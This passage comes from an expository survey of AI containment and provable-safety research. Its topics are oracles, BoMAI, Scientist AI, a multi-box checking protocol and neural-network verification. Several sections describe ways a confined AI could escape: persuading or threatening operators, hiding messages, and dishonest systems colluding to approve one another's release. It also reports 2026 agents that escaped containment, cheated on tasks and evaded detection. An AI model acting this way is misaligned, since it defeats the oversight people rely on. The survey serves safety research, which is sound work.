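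A daily limit on payments meets both conditions, because the gate can keep a running total. So does a rule that the agent must send nothing after the user withdraws its access. But a gate cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate cannot reverse a payment that has gone through, and blocking one may interfere with an agent that was about to send the confirmation.

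To enforce a rule against emailing personal information to strangers, the gate can compare the recipient with a list, but it also has to recognise personal information. Any program that does this will sometimes make mistakes. Ray's theorem gives a guarantee only if the gate receives correct answers to questions like whether an email contains personal information.

Harm is much harder to identify than personal information. A gate can block every network connection, but it cannot recognise every sentence that might lead a minister to make a disastrous decision, because that would require predicting how the minister and everyone else would react. Enforcement therefore avoids the halting problem only for actions that designers can describe precisely.

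Keeping secrets also needs a different approach, because noninterference compares two possible runs and a gate can check only one. Designers can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as never giving the secret to a program that can publish anything.

The theorems therefore affect some of the proposals for containers much more than others:

| Claim about a container | Do the theorems defeat it? |
|---|---|
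| A filter can let through every harmless program and stop every harmful one. | Yes, if the programs can be of any kind and run for any length of time. |
| Watching any AI in a simulated world for long enough will show whether it is safe to release. | Yes, because it may behave differently later. |
| An oracle can release only the answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined". | No. A simple program can check each answer. |
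| A program in Lampson's total isolation cannot call any other program. | No. The operating system can refuse every call. |
| A particular container blocks every action on a list. | No. It may have a proof, and some containers do. |
| The permitted answers will never lead people to do harm. | They do not address it, because it depends on the readers. |

The claims that survive still depend on the container's trusted base.

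### Yampolskiy's case that AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) concludes that people cannot stay fully and safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it, a broader claim than that containers cannot work. He thinks the best they can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers inadequate when human survival is at stake. He also objects that researchers have been working on control without showing that the problem has a solution, whereas computer scientists normally check first that a problem is not known to be unsolvable.

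Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully verify and control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution to it would also cover the easier ones. This is true, but a proof that the hardest case is impossible to control wouldn't show that the easier ones are too. Even if nobody could control a superintelligence that rewrites itself freely, people might be able to control one that cannot change its own code.

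He replies that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the hardest case. That may be right, but it is a prediction about what people will build, and computability theory cannot establish it. He also argues that partial safety does not exist where extinction is possible. By that standard, a container would be a failure even if it cut the risk of extinction from one in ten to one in a thousand, which would be an enormous improvement, though not a solution.

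Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which one counterexample would refute. None of the theorems from 2016 to 2026 supports a claim that broad, since each rules out a general method but leaves open whether particular designs could be safe. But nobody has yet produced a superintelligence design with a proof that people could control it. Yampolskiy expects confinement to work only temporarily, and thinks developers probably need to shape an AI's motives while designing it.

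## Confined systems designed to have no reason to leave, 2017 to 2026

Designers can both confine a system and shape its motives by giving it an objective that nothing outside its container can help it achieve. The system doesn't have to care about people, as long as it gains nothing by influencing them.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume, as a worst case, that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that escape would bring it the highest possible reward. Such an oracle would give that answer to earn the reward.

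Their *counterfactual oracle* can't. Most of the time, the operators switch it off with no reward and only then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Let $F$ be the quantity to forecast and $o$ the oracle's answer, and let $I$ be 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 when people read it. The reward is

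$$R = I \cdot S(F, o)$$

where $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the oracle gets its highest average score by reporting the value it really expects. Because it can score only when its answer stays hidden, it reports the value it expects $F$ to have if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise make 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. A published forecast of 10.5 is self-fulfilling, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

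Suppose the chance of hiding is 1% and the score is $100 - (F - o)^2$, or zero for a message that isn't a forecast.

| Answer | Reward if the oracle is always graded after publication | Average reward for the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96.8 | 1.0 |
| 10.5 | 100 | 0.8 |
| A message that gets the oracle released | The highest possible | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle answers 6, so its published forecasts are wrong. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for hidden answers but not for published ones. A reader who knows how investors react can correct for this error, but it is hard to correct for an oracle that chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts according to its own objective.

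Some forecasts prevent what they predict, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a warning is meant to do this. If an oracle warns that a dam will burst and engineers repair it in time, the forecast turns out to be wrong, so an oracle graded after publication is penalised for its most useful answer. A counterfactual oracle avoids this penalty because it is graded only in cases where nobody sees its warning, but in those cases the dam bursts. The operators can't solve this by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

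Hiding 1% of answers also makes learning slow, because collecting 1,000 graded answers takes about 100,000 questions, or nearly three years at a hundred a day. The machine can grade only what it can measure, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. Real warnings then need not be lost, but the system has to work out from other evidence what would happen in that world.

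The design also fails if the oracle can tell which answers people will read. Those answers all earn zero, so the oracle has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth.

### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* picks from a list of answers its designers believe to be safe. People always read its choice, and it earns a reward for each answer separately. If it instead aimed to maximise its total reward over many questions, it might give a series of harmless answers that together formed a dangerous one.

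Since people read every answer, self-fulfilling forecasts are a problem again. Suppose the oracle must name whichever of two shares will rise more. Without a recommendation, share A would rise 5% and share B 4%. If the oracle names A, a large company, investors who see the answer raise A's gain to 6%, while B still gains 4%. If it names B, a small company, they raise B's gain to 14%, while A still gains 5%. Either answer is correct and gets full reward, so the oracle's choice decides which share rises more. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

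The answers on the list can be hard to check. To learn which research project is most promising, a funder could pay for both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did, even if that judgement is entirely subjective.

Several oracles can together give an answer that is longer than the limit for one oracle. If 5 bits is the longest message known to be safe, a question with 1,024 possible answers needs two oracles, each supplying half of a 10-bit answer. This is safe if the operators can check the first half before they ask for the second, but if they can grade only the whole answer, each oracle might supply half of a message that frees them both.

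### An unambitious agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduces BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that can write free text but has no use for power over the outside world. BoMAI is related to AIXI and, like AIXI, is impossible to run.

BoMAI's computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator, disconnected from everything outside. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator can leave by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens and sets the reward for every remaining step to zero. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.

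Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI has completed four. If it persuaded the operator to go out and seize a power station on its behalf, it would lose up to 6 points from the remaining steps. Nothing the operator did outside could earn those points back, because BoMAI's score for the episode is final before the operator leaves.

BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who sometimes takes over for a whole episode. The probability of this is the information BoMAI expects to gain from watching, multiplied by a constant and capped at 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, so BoMAI consults the mentor less and less. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but have not proved this.

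### How the prior keeps the outside world out

BoMAI gains nothing from influence outside the room, but it has to learn this and may not do so from ordinary experience. It might infer that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the door opens. Both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well as long as nobody has ever altered the memory, but the second gives BoMAI a reason to recruit someone to alter it.

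Cohen and colleagues use the prior to favour the harmless belief. Each of BoMAI's models of the world is a program limited to $\ell$ bits of memory during an episode, with unlimited memory between episodes. The model's prior weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1.

A harmless model, which treats the outside world as frozen during an episode, can postpone simulating it until the door opens. But a dangerous model, in which outside events affect the current reward, must simulate those events before it can output the reward, so it should need more cells. If the harmless model needs 1,000 cells and the dangerous one 1,020, the dangerous model has about a millionth of the harmless one's weight when $\beta = 1/2$, and $10^{-20}$ of it when $\beta = 1/10$. BoMAI plans each episode with its single most probable model, so it uses the harmless one.

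*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) also counts the program's internal states as memory, because doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding a cell.

A model is *benign* if the reward it predicts corresponds to something real that does not depend on what this episode's actions cause outside the room. The main theorem is

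$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} \Pr\big[\text{from some episode onwards, every model BoMAI plans with is benign}\big] = 1.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as anyone likes about the consequences of what BoMAI actually does.
2. If $\beta$ is small enough, BoMAI will probably stop choosing models that need more memory than a perfectly accurate one.
3. By assumption, every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than that. BoMAI therefore stops choosing such models.

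### What the theorem assumes

The *Prior Support* assumption is that the true model of the world and the mentor's true policy are among those BoMAI considers. Nobody can run BoMAI because meeting this assumption would require it to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and the argument requires a room that leaks no information while the door is closed, so the container is part of the trusted base.

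The *Space Requirements* assumption, used in the third step, is the most doubtful. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence among programs that had scored above the median on ten standard control tasks. They used the width of each program's neural network as a measure of memory and found that larger environments generally needed wider networks. A pendulum described by 3 numbers needed a width of 8, and a walking robot described by 24 needed 400. But a harder course for the same robot, also described by 24 numbers, needed 1,600. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. It shows that larger environments tend to take more memory, but the theorem assumes that every accurate but dangerous model takes more memory than the true one. A single exception could be serious, because the penalty on memory would then favour the dangerous model. With $\beta = 1/2$, a dangerous model 20 cells smaller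 than the harmless one would start out about a million times more probable.

"Asymptotically" means that the guarantee applies only from some episode onwards, and the theorem puts no limit on how late that episode can be. Before then, BoMAI might plan with a dangerous model, and one successful escape would make the later guarantee worthless. Making $\beta$ smaller increases the chance that BoMAI eventually becomes safe, but it also reduces the weight of the true model, so BoMAI may need much more evidence to learn.

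Cohen and colleagues offer only informal reassurance about this early period. The mentor can open the door early a few times, which quickly teaches BoMAI that an open door means no more reward. BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, so they expect it to learn this long before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but much less so for a language model, which learns about the world from human writing before it enters the room.

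Even a benign BoMAI earns its reward by convincing the operator, who may not notice a mistake. Cohen and colleagues describe a version that is rewarded for improving the operator's forecasts instead. The operator reads BoMAI's text and states a probability for some event, and BoMAI's score is the natural logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the outcome. If the event occurs, a forecast of 90% rather than 50% raises the score from −0.69 to −0.11.

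BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent any threatened damage by doing nothing after leaving. That is true, but this defence relies on the operator reasoning clearly while frightened.

### Scientist AI

BoMAI has a goal that the outside world cannot help it achieve. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals. It would explain and predict, help researchers, and act as a guardrail on AI agents that other people build.

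The nonprofit LawZero published a formal safety case for the idea, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) attribute unwanted goals to the current practice of training models to imitate human writing, which is full of human drives, and then rewarding them for the effects of their outputs.

To keep the predictor from imitating the text it learns from, the training data would separate facts from claims. If a shop advertises that its tyres never burst, the data records only that the shop said so. Whether the tyres burst is a separate unknown, and the predictor must estimate its probability from everything else it has learned. When asked about the tyres, the predictor then gives that estimate instead of repeating the advertisement. Bengio and colleagues specify what this sorting must achieve but give no finished program for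 it.

Training would use a fixed data set and never select a predictor because of what happened after people used its predictions. The predictor may forecast the consequences of its own answers, but training would not reward it for causing them.

Ordinary code around the predictor would decide what to release. Suppose the predictor estimates a 1% risk of a certain harm if the code withholds an answer and a 3% risk if the code releases it. The odds of harm are then 1 to 99 and 3 to 97, and their natural logarithms differ by about 1.1. If the permitted difference is 1, the code withholds the answer. The code would also handle self-fulfilling forecasts. For the company whose published forecast changes its profit, the predictor could estimate the effect of each possible forecast, and the code would look for one that remains true once published. If there are several, the code would choose one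 by a written rule that people can inspect.

The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training favours some over others. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous predictors at most a thousand times more common, the chance that training produces one is at most one in a million.

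Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors in the same direction, and that $C$ is small because training never rewards such errors. Both arguments are reasonable, but the theorem does little more than multiply $R$ and $C$, so its result depends almost entirely on their values. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, interactions between several predictors, or agents that people build on top of a predictor.

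### Superintelligences that check one another

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes that confined superintelligences check one another's alignment. Several very different systems are kept in separate boxes and cannot communicate with people or directly with one another. Each can propose changes to itself and submit a proof that it is aligned. The others judge these submissions without seeing one another's verdicts. They can also report hidden messages, and the protocol destroys any system found to have sent one.

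To decide which verdicts are right without an outside judge, the protocol finds the largest group of systems that usually agree with one another and treats the group's majority view as the truth. Systems that match this view gain reputation. A system leaves its box only if it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof.

Like Armstrong's check of asking several oracles the same question, this depends on liars being unable to coordinate. Negozio compares it to a professor questioning students who say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor asks each student separately which tyre it was.

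In the formal version, two honest systems that each err independently on 10% of items agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on 50%. With ten systems and 200 items, the theorem gives about a 99% chance that a suitable agreement threshold picks out exactly the honest systems.

The 50% assumption is very hard to defend. Liars can agree without having spoken, as when they all name the front left tyre because it comes to mind first. Suppose six of the ten systems are dishonest, and each independently decides to accept every proof and every request and to deny every report of a hidden message. Each could easily think of this strategy, since they all want to get out. The six would then agree with one another 100% of the time and form the largest group, so the protocol would treat their answers as the truth and they could approve one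 another's release.

Honest systems can also fail together, like the layers of a container. If five of them each err 10% of the time, their majority is wrong in less than 1% of cases when the errors are independent, but in 10% when all five learned the same mistakes. Negozio assumes that people can make the systems different enough to prevent this, but doesn't say how.

Negozio also argues that if nobody detects a hidden message, nobody has received it, so it can't help the systems collude. But an accomplice could detect the message and not report it. The proposal assumes that secure boxes already exist, and he concedes that using many of them raises the total risk of an escape. If each of ten boxes has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10%.

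### Whether a trained system has the objective its designers chose

BoMAI pursues its stated objective by definition, because its formula has it choose the actions with the highest expected reward in the current episode. A neural network has no such formula inside it. Training adjusts the network until its behaviour scores well, and different aims can produce the same behaviour.

Training a network in BoMAI's room could produce one that optimises only for reward in the current episode, or one that optimises for all the reward it will ever receive. If training never offers a chance to give up reward now for more later, both behave identically and get the same score. Only the first has no reason to leave the room.

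Some evidence suggests that this worry is realistic. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the AI agents that escaped containment in 2026 did so to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Their behaviour shows that developers can't infer a system's aims from the task they gave it. It doesn't refute the Scientist AI design, because these agents weren't predictors trained in the way that design requires.

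Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor with a hidden aim would have to bias many safety judgements in a consistent direction, which would make it less accurate, and training penalises inaccuracy. But a system that lied only on a few crucial questions would lose very little accuracy. The reply works if such systems are rare at every level of accuracy and training doesn't happen to favour them, but nobody has measured either. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a predictor might hold beliefs it can't put into words, which would not appear in its explanations.

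### When people act on the answers

People can still use a system with no aims of its own to pursue theirs. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study an AI that advises a defender but can't tell the defender from an attacker, so both can get the same advice. They prove that, for a large class of zero-sum games, advice that gives the defender the best strategy in every game also lets the attacker find the best attack. Once the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, they only have to solve a set of linear equations to work out their reply.

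In one of the smaller examples, a treasure is hidden in one of two places. Two players each search one place, and they share the treasure equally if they both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, the defender gets three quarters on average. If it tells both players, each gets half, the same as without advice.

The theorem concerns advice that is as helpful as possible, and a less helpful AI can sometimes do better. In another of their games, revealing the truth in all four equally likely situations leaves the defender with an average of one half, while revealing it in only two raises the average to three quarters. Operators can also avoid the problem by vetting users or sending advice privately. Mattsson and colleagues note that advice may change the situation it was meant for. A defender who learns enough to sabotage the attacker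 becomes an attacker too, which makes it unclear whom the AI should help.

A user can turn an oracle into an agent, as in Armstrong's example of a second machine that carries out the oracle's answers. A short program could do the same with Scientist AI by asking the predictor which of a thousand plans is most likely to make the program's owner rich, then carrying out that plan. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't prevent this kind of use. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends surrounding Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. The predictor could also block plans that seem likely to do harm, but only if whoever runs the program leaves this safeguard switched on.

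## Proving that an AI system is safe, 2017 to 2026

BoMAI's theorem is about a formula that cannot be run, and the safety case for Scientist AI depends on two quantities that nobody has measured. Other researchers try to prove properties of what a trained neural network computes, a smaller problem that they can sometimes solve completely. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs, because a network of fixed size does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input.

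### How to prove something about a network

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers learned in training, called *parameters*, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an *input region* and an *output condition*. It tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. It can disprove this by finding a *counterexample*, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier runs out of time before doing either, the result is inconclusive.

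Take a tiny network with two inputs, $x$ and $y$, which can each be anything from 0 to 1:

$$f(x,y) = \text{ReLU}(x-y) + \text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

The condition is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method of proof, *interval bounds*, computes the range of each part separately. Both $x-y$ and $x+y-1$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the condition. The two ReLUs can't both reach 1, because the first does so only when $y$ is 0 and the second only when $y$ is 1, but interval bounds don't take into account that both contain the same $y$.

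*Case-splitting* divides the problem into cases according to whether the number inside each ReLU is positive or negative. Within each case the formula has no ReLUs left, so its largest value is easy to find.

| Case | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| $x \ge y$ and $x+y \ge 1$ | $2x-1$ | 1 |
| $x \ge y$ and $x+y \le 1$ | $x-y$ | 1 |
| $x \le y$ and $x+y \ge 1$ | $x+y-1$ | 1 |
| $x \le y$ and $x+y \le 1$ | 0 | 0 |

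The true maximum is 1, so the condition holds. Of these two methods, only case-splitting proves it. But each ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs could have $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$.

The best current verifiers start with something in between. They replace each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For a number $z$ between −1 and 1, ReLU($z$) is at most $(z+1)/2$, which gives

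$$f(x,y) \;\le\; \frac{x-y+1}{2} + \frac{x+y}{2} \;=\; x + \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; 1.5.$$

This proves the condition without splitting it into cases, because the lines depend on $y$, which cancels out. It could not prove that the output is at most 1.4. To prove that, a verifier can cut the input region in half at $y = 1/2$ and draw tighter lines for each half, which lowers the bound to about 1.33. Repeating this wherever the bound is still too loose is called *branch and bound*.

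### What verifiers could do by 2026

In 2017 the verifier Reluplex showed that case-splitting could work on networks of practical interest, because it split only the ReLUs it had to. Its best-known test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track.

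| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The label is right throughout a region that contains rewordings of a sentence | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel value | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
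| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to the picture | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard these problems are. The winner settled every problem about VGG-16 but little more than half of those about transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters. A transformer multiplies together numbers that all depend on the input, and straight lines fit such products less well than they fit ReLUs. The transformers had already been cut down to two or three layers to make them manageable.

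This matters because today's leading language models are transformers. Developers no longer publish the sizes of these models, but GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. That is about 1,300 times as many as VGG-16 and 2.3 million times as many as the largest network in the vision transformer test.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gets closer to a real language model. It tests whether GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, would choose the same next token if the numbers representing its input shifted slightly. For one size of shift, the method certified 40% of 50 samples, using bounds with a safety factor of 2. With a factor of 1.5 it certified 54%, but spot checks found that some certificates were false. The checks found no false certificates with the larger factor, but they could have missed some, so the result is closer to a very good test than to a proof.

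Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it less accurate. In another of the competition's problem sets, one network correctly labels 84% of a standard collection of small photographs, and a verifier can prove that 66% of them keep their correct label when every pixel value changes by up to 2/255. A network trained to withstand changes four times as large correctly labels only 57%, and a verifier can prove the result for 35%.

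### Trusting the verifier and the question

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check, so the verifier belongs in the trusted base. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once.

Some false claims of proof would be hard to catch. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT may be better at transformers. But the α,β-CROWN team, which set these problems, had already removed most of the pictures with known counterexamples, so a false claim would probably have gone unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every verifier to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

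Even a correct proof may cover less than it seems to. The sentence classifiers in the table are meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that reads those numbers. If the language model turns an unusual wording into numbers outside the region, the proof does not apply to that wording. Verifiers found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

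### Provably safe systems

In a 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that because neural networks are messy, people should avoid relying on them directly and instead demand proofs about the programs and machines that an AI system designs for them. The paper's examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, machines that cannot make the DNA of certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

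The program can also come from a neural network. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add. An automated method analysed the network and produced Python code that did the same thing, and his team used Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data.

Addition is a favourable case because a short program for it exists. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist, who can usually program a method for steering a rocket but not the method they use to recognise their own mother. A system restricted to skills it can write as verified code would be safer but would lose many of the abilities that make neural networks useful.

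### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a network connects its inputs to its outputs, whereas people mostly care about what happens afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to close this gap with three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
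- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not

Suppose that a neural network controls the outlet of a reservoir. In the world model, rivers add between 0 and 3 metres of water a day, and the outlet can release up to 4. The specification is that the level must never rise above 10 metres. If today's level is $h$ and the network releases at least $h-7$, then tomorrow's level is at most

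$$h + 3 - (h - 7) = 10.$$

The verifier therefore only has to prove that the network releases at least $h-7$ at every level from 0 to 10. This is the same kind of problem as those in the competition, and it is easy because the network has a single input. The proof then covers every possible sequence of wet and dry days, regardless of how the network came to behave as it does, whether anyone understands it, or how they confine it.

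World models for real systems would be much more complicated than the reservoir's. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if they worked. A simulator that is an unexplained neural network ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proven to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. The researchers also rank specifications, from none at all, through handwritten rules for limited properties, such as the reservoir's rule, to a complete statement of everything that people might want.

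They defend the effort by comparing AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of mathematical models more than it supports proof, because engineers also test their materials and build bridges several times stronger than their calculations require.

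### Two institutions behind the idea

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. Its aims were to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its proposals.

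The programme has since changed direction. ARIA (2025) dropped a plan to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the work, because general models seemed likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for that team to tools for writing and checking proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, the new director, Ammann, writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and hardware.

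By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, was originally meant to guarantee what an AI system does in the world. Its new goal is more achievable but different, since most of the new work protects other systems from attack.

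The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), founded in 2026 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, aims to make superintelligence "safe by design". Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, an AI researcher who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They want to define safety precisely, design systems that provably meet the definitions, prove what is impossible, and find out whether guarantees still hold when people combine several systems into one.

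They take the history of their own field, cryptography, as their model. Codemakers once invented ciphers and patched them after attackers broke them. Then researchers defined exactly what a secure cipher was and built ones that met the definition under stated assumptions, and some of these have withstood decades of attack. Goldwasser helped to set this encouraging precedent. But a cipher has a narrow job, and cryptographers can say exactly what an attacker may see and do. RESI has yet to settle its research topics, and it will have to find definitions for systems that could be used for almost anything.

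### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the best-known critique of these proposals, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so they will give strong guarantees about programs but only rough ones about the physical world. Formal verification of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 ruled out certain faults in the program, but not a broken transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

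The reservoir has the same weakness. If a storm brings 5 metres of water when the level is already at 10, the level will reach 11 even with the outlet fully open, and the proof will still be correct.

Biology is much harder to model than a reservoir. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to bound the risk that a DNA-making machine produces something harmful. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus affects people would mean simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. The measurements needed to start such a simulation don't exist either. Google scientists took years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

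In the discussion below *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answered that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has formal models built on it. Another participant objected that nobody could use the theory to predict in detail how water freezes without having seen it happen. Omohundro may well be right about the theory, but a verifier needs a model it can calculate with.

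His better reply is that engineers can choose to build machines that are easy to verify, which is similar to CSER's reply about programs. A reader of Dickson's post likewise points out that proving a machine never makes any DNA sequence on a list of known pathogens does not require simulating the body. This guarantee would be useful and seems within reach, but it would not cover a new pathogen designed by a superintelligence.

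Dalrymple and colleagues would deal with uncertainty by making the world model cautious. For example, the model need not predict what a person will do if the verifier checks everything the person might do. But a model can be so cautious that no controller passes verification. This would happen if the reservoir's designers allowed for an inflow of 6 metres a day, because the outlet can release only 4.

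They also argue that the objection applies to every approach to safety, since each one relies on assumptions about the world and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is correct, and explicit assumptions are an advantage over testing. But making assumptions explicit doesn't make them more likely to be true, and a proof adds little confidence where its assumptions are doubtful.

Another reply is that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out elaborate, dangerous plans. But people might not be able to read or check such a model. The AI also needs to predict the effects of only the plan it has chosen, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

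### Whether anyone can specify harm

The reservoir's specification does not cover the village downstream, so a network can satisfy it while emptying the reservoir in one night and drowning people. The designers can add rules about the village and perhaps about fish, but they have to think of each rule themselves.

Dickson's example is a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. A true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when taken out of context, and the designers cannot know where a reply will end up. Another critic in the same discussion considers software, a simpler case. Programmers can prove that their own program behaves as they intended, but it is much harder to prove that a series of innocent-looking messages from it will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database. That proof would have to cover everything that might go wrong in every system the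 program can reach.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They call "harm" vague and expect specifications to become harder to write as systems become more general. They suggest substitutes for harm that are easier to specify, different rules for different uses, or a logical rule in which neural networks recognise concepts that nobody can define. The last option could make specifications much more expressive, but it puts an unverified network back into the trusted base.

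Omohundro's answer is to specify the safety of the things people depend on rather than the AI's behaviour. Rules such as "a cryptographic key must not leak" or "a chip must not run without permission" are short and exact. His critic points out that a hostile AI could build its own equipment in a hidden place, where these protections would not apply. Omohundro agrees that the problem is "potentially huge" and says that his long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure. This would require a level of international cooperation that ARIA no longer relies on, even for a gatekeeper.

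### How long a proof lasts

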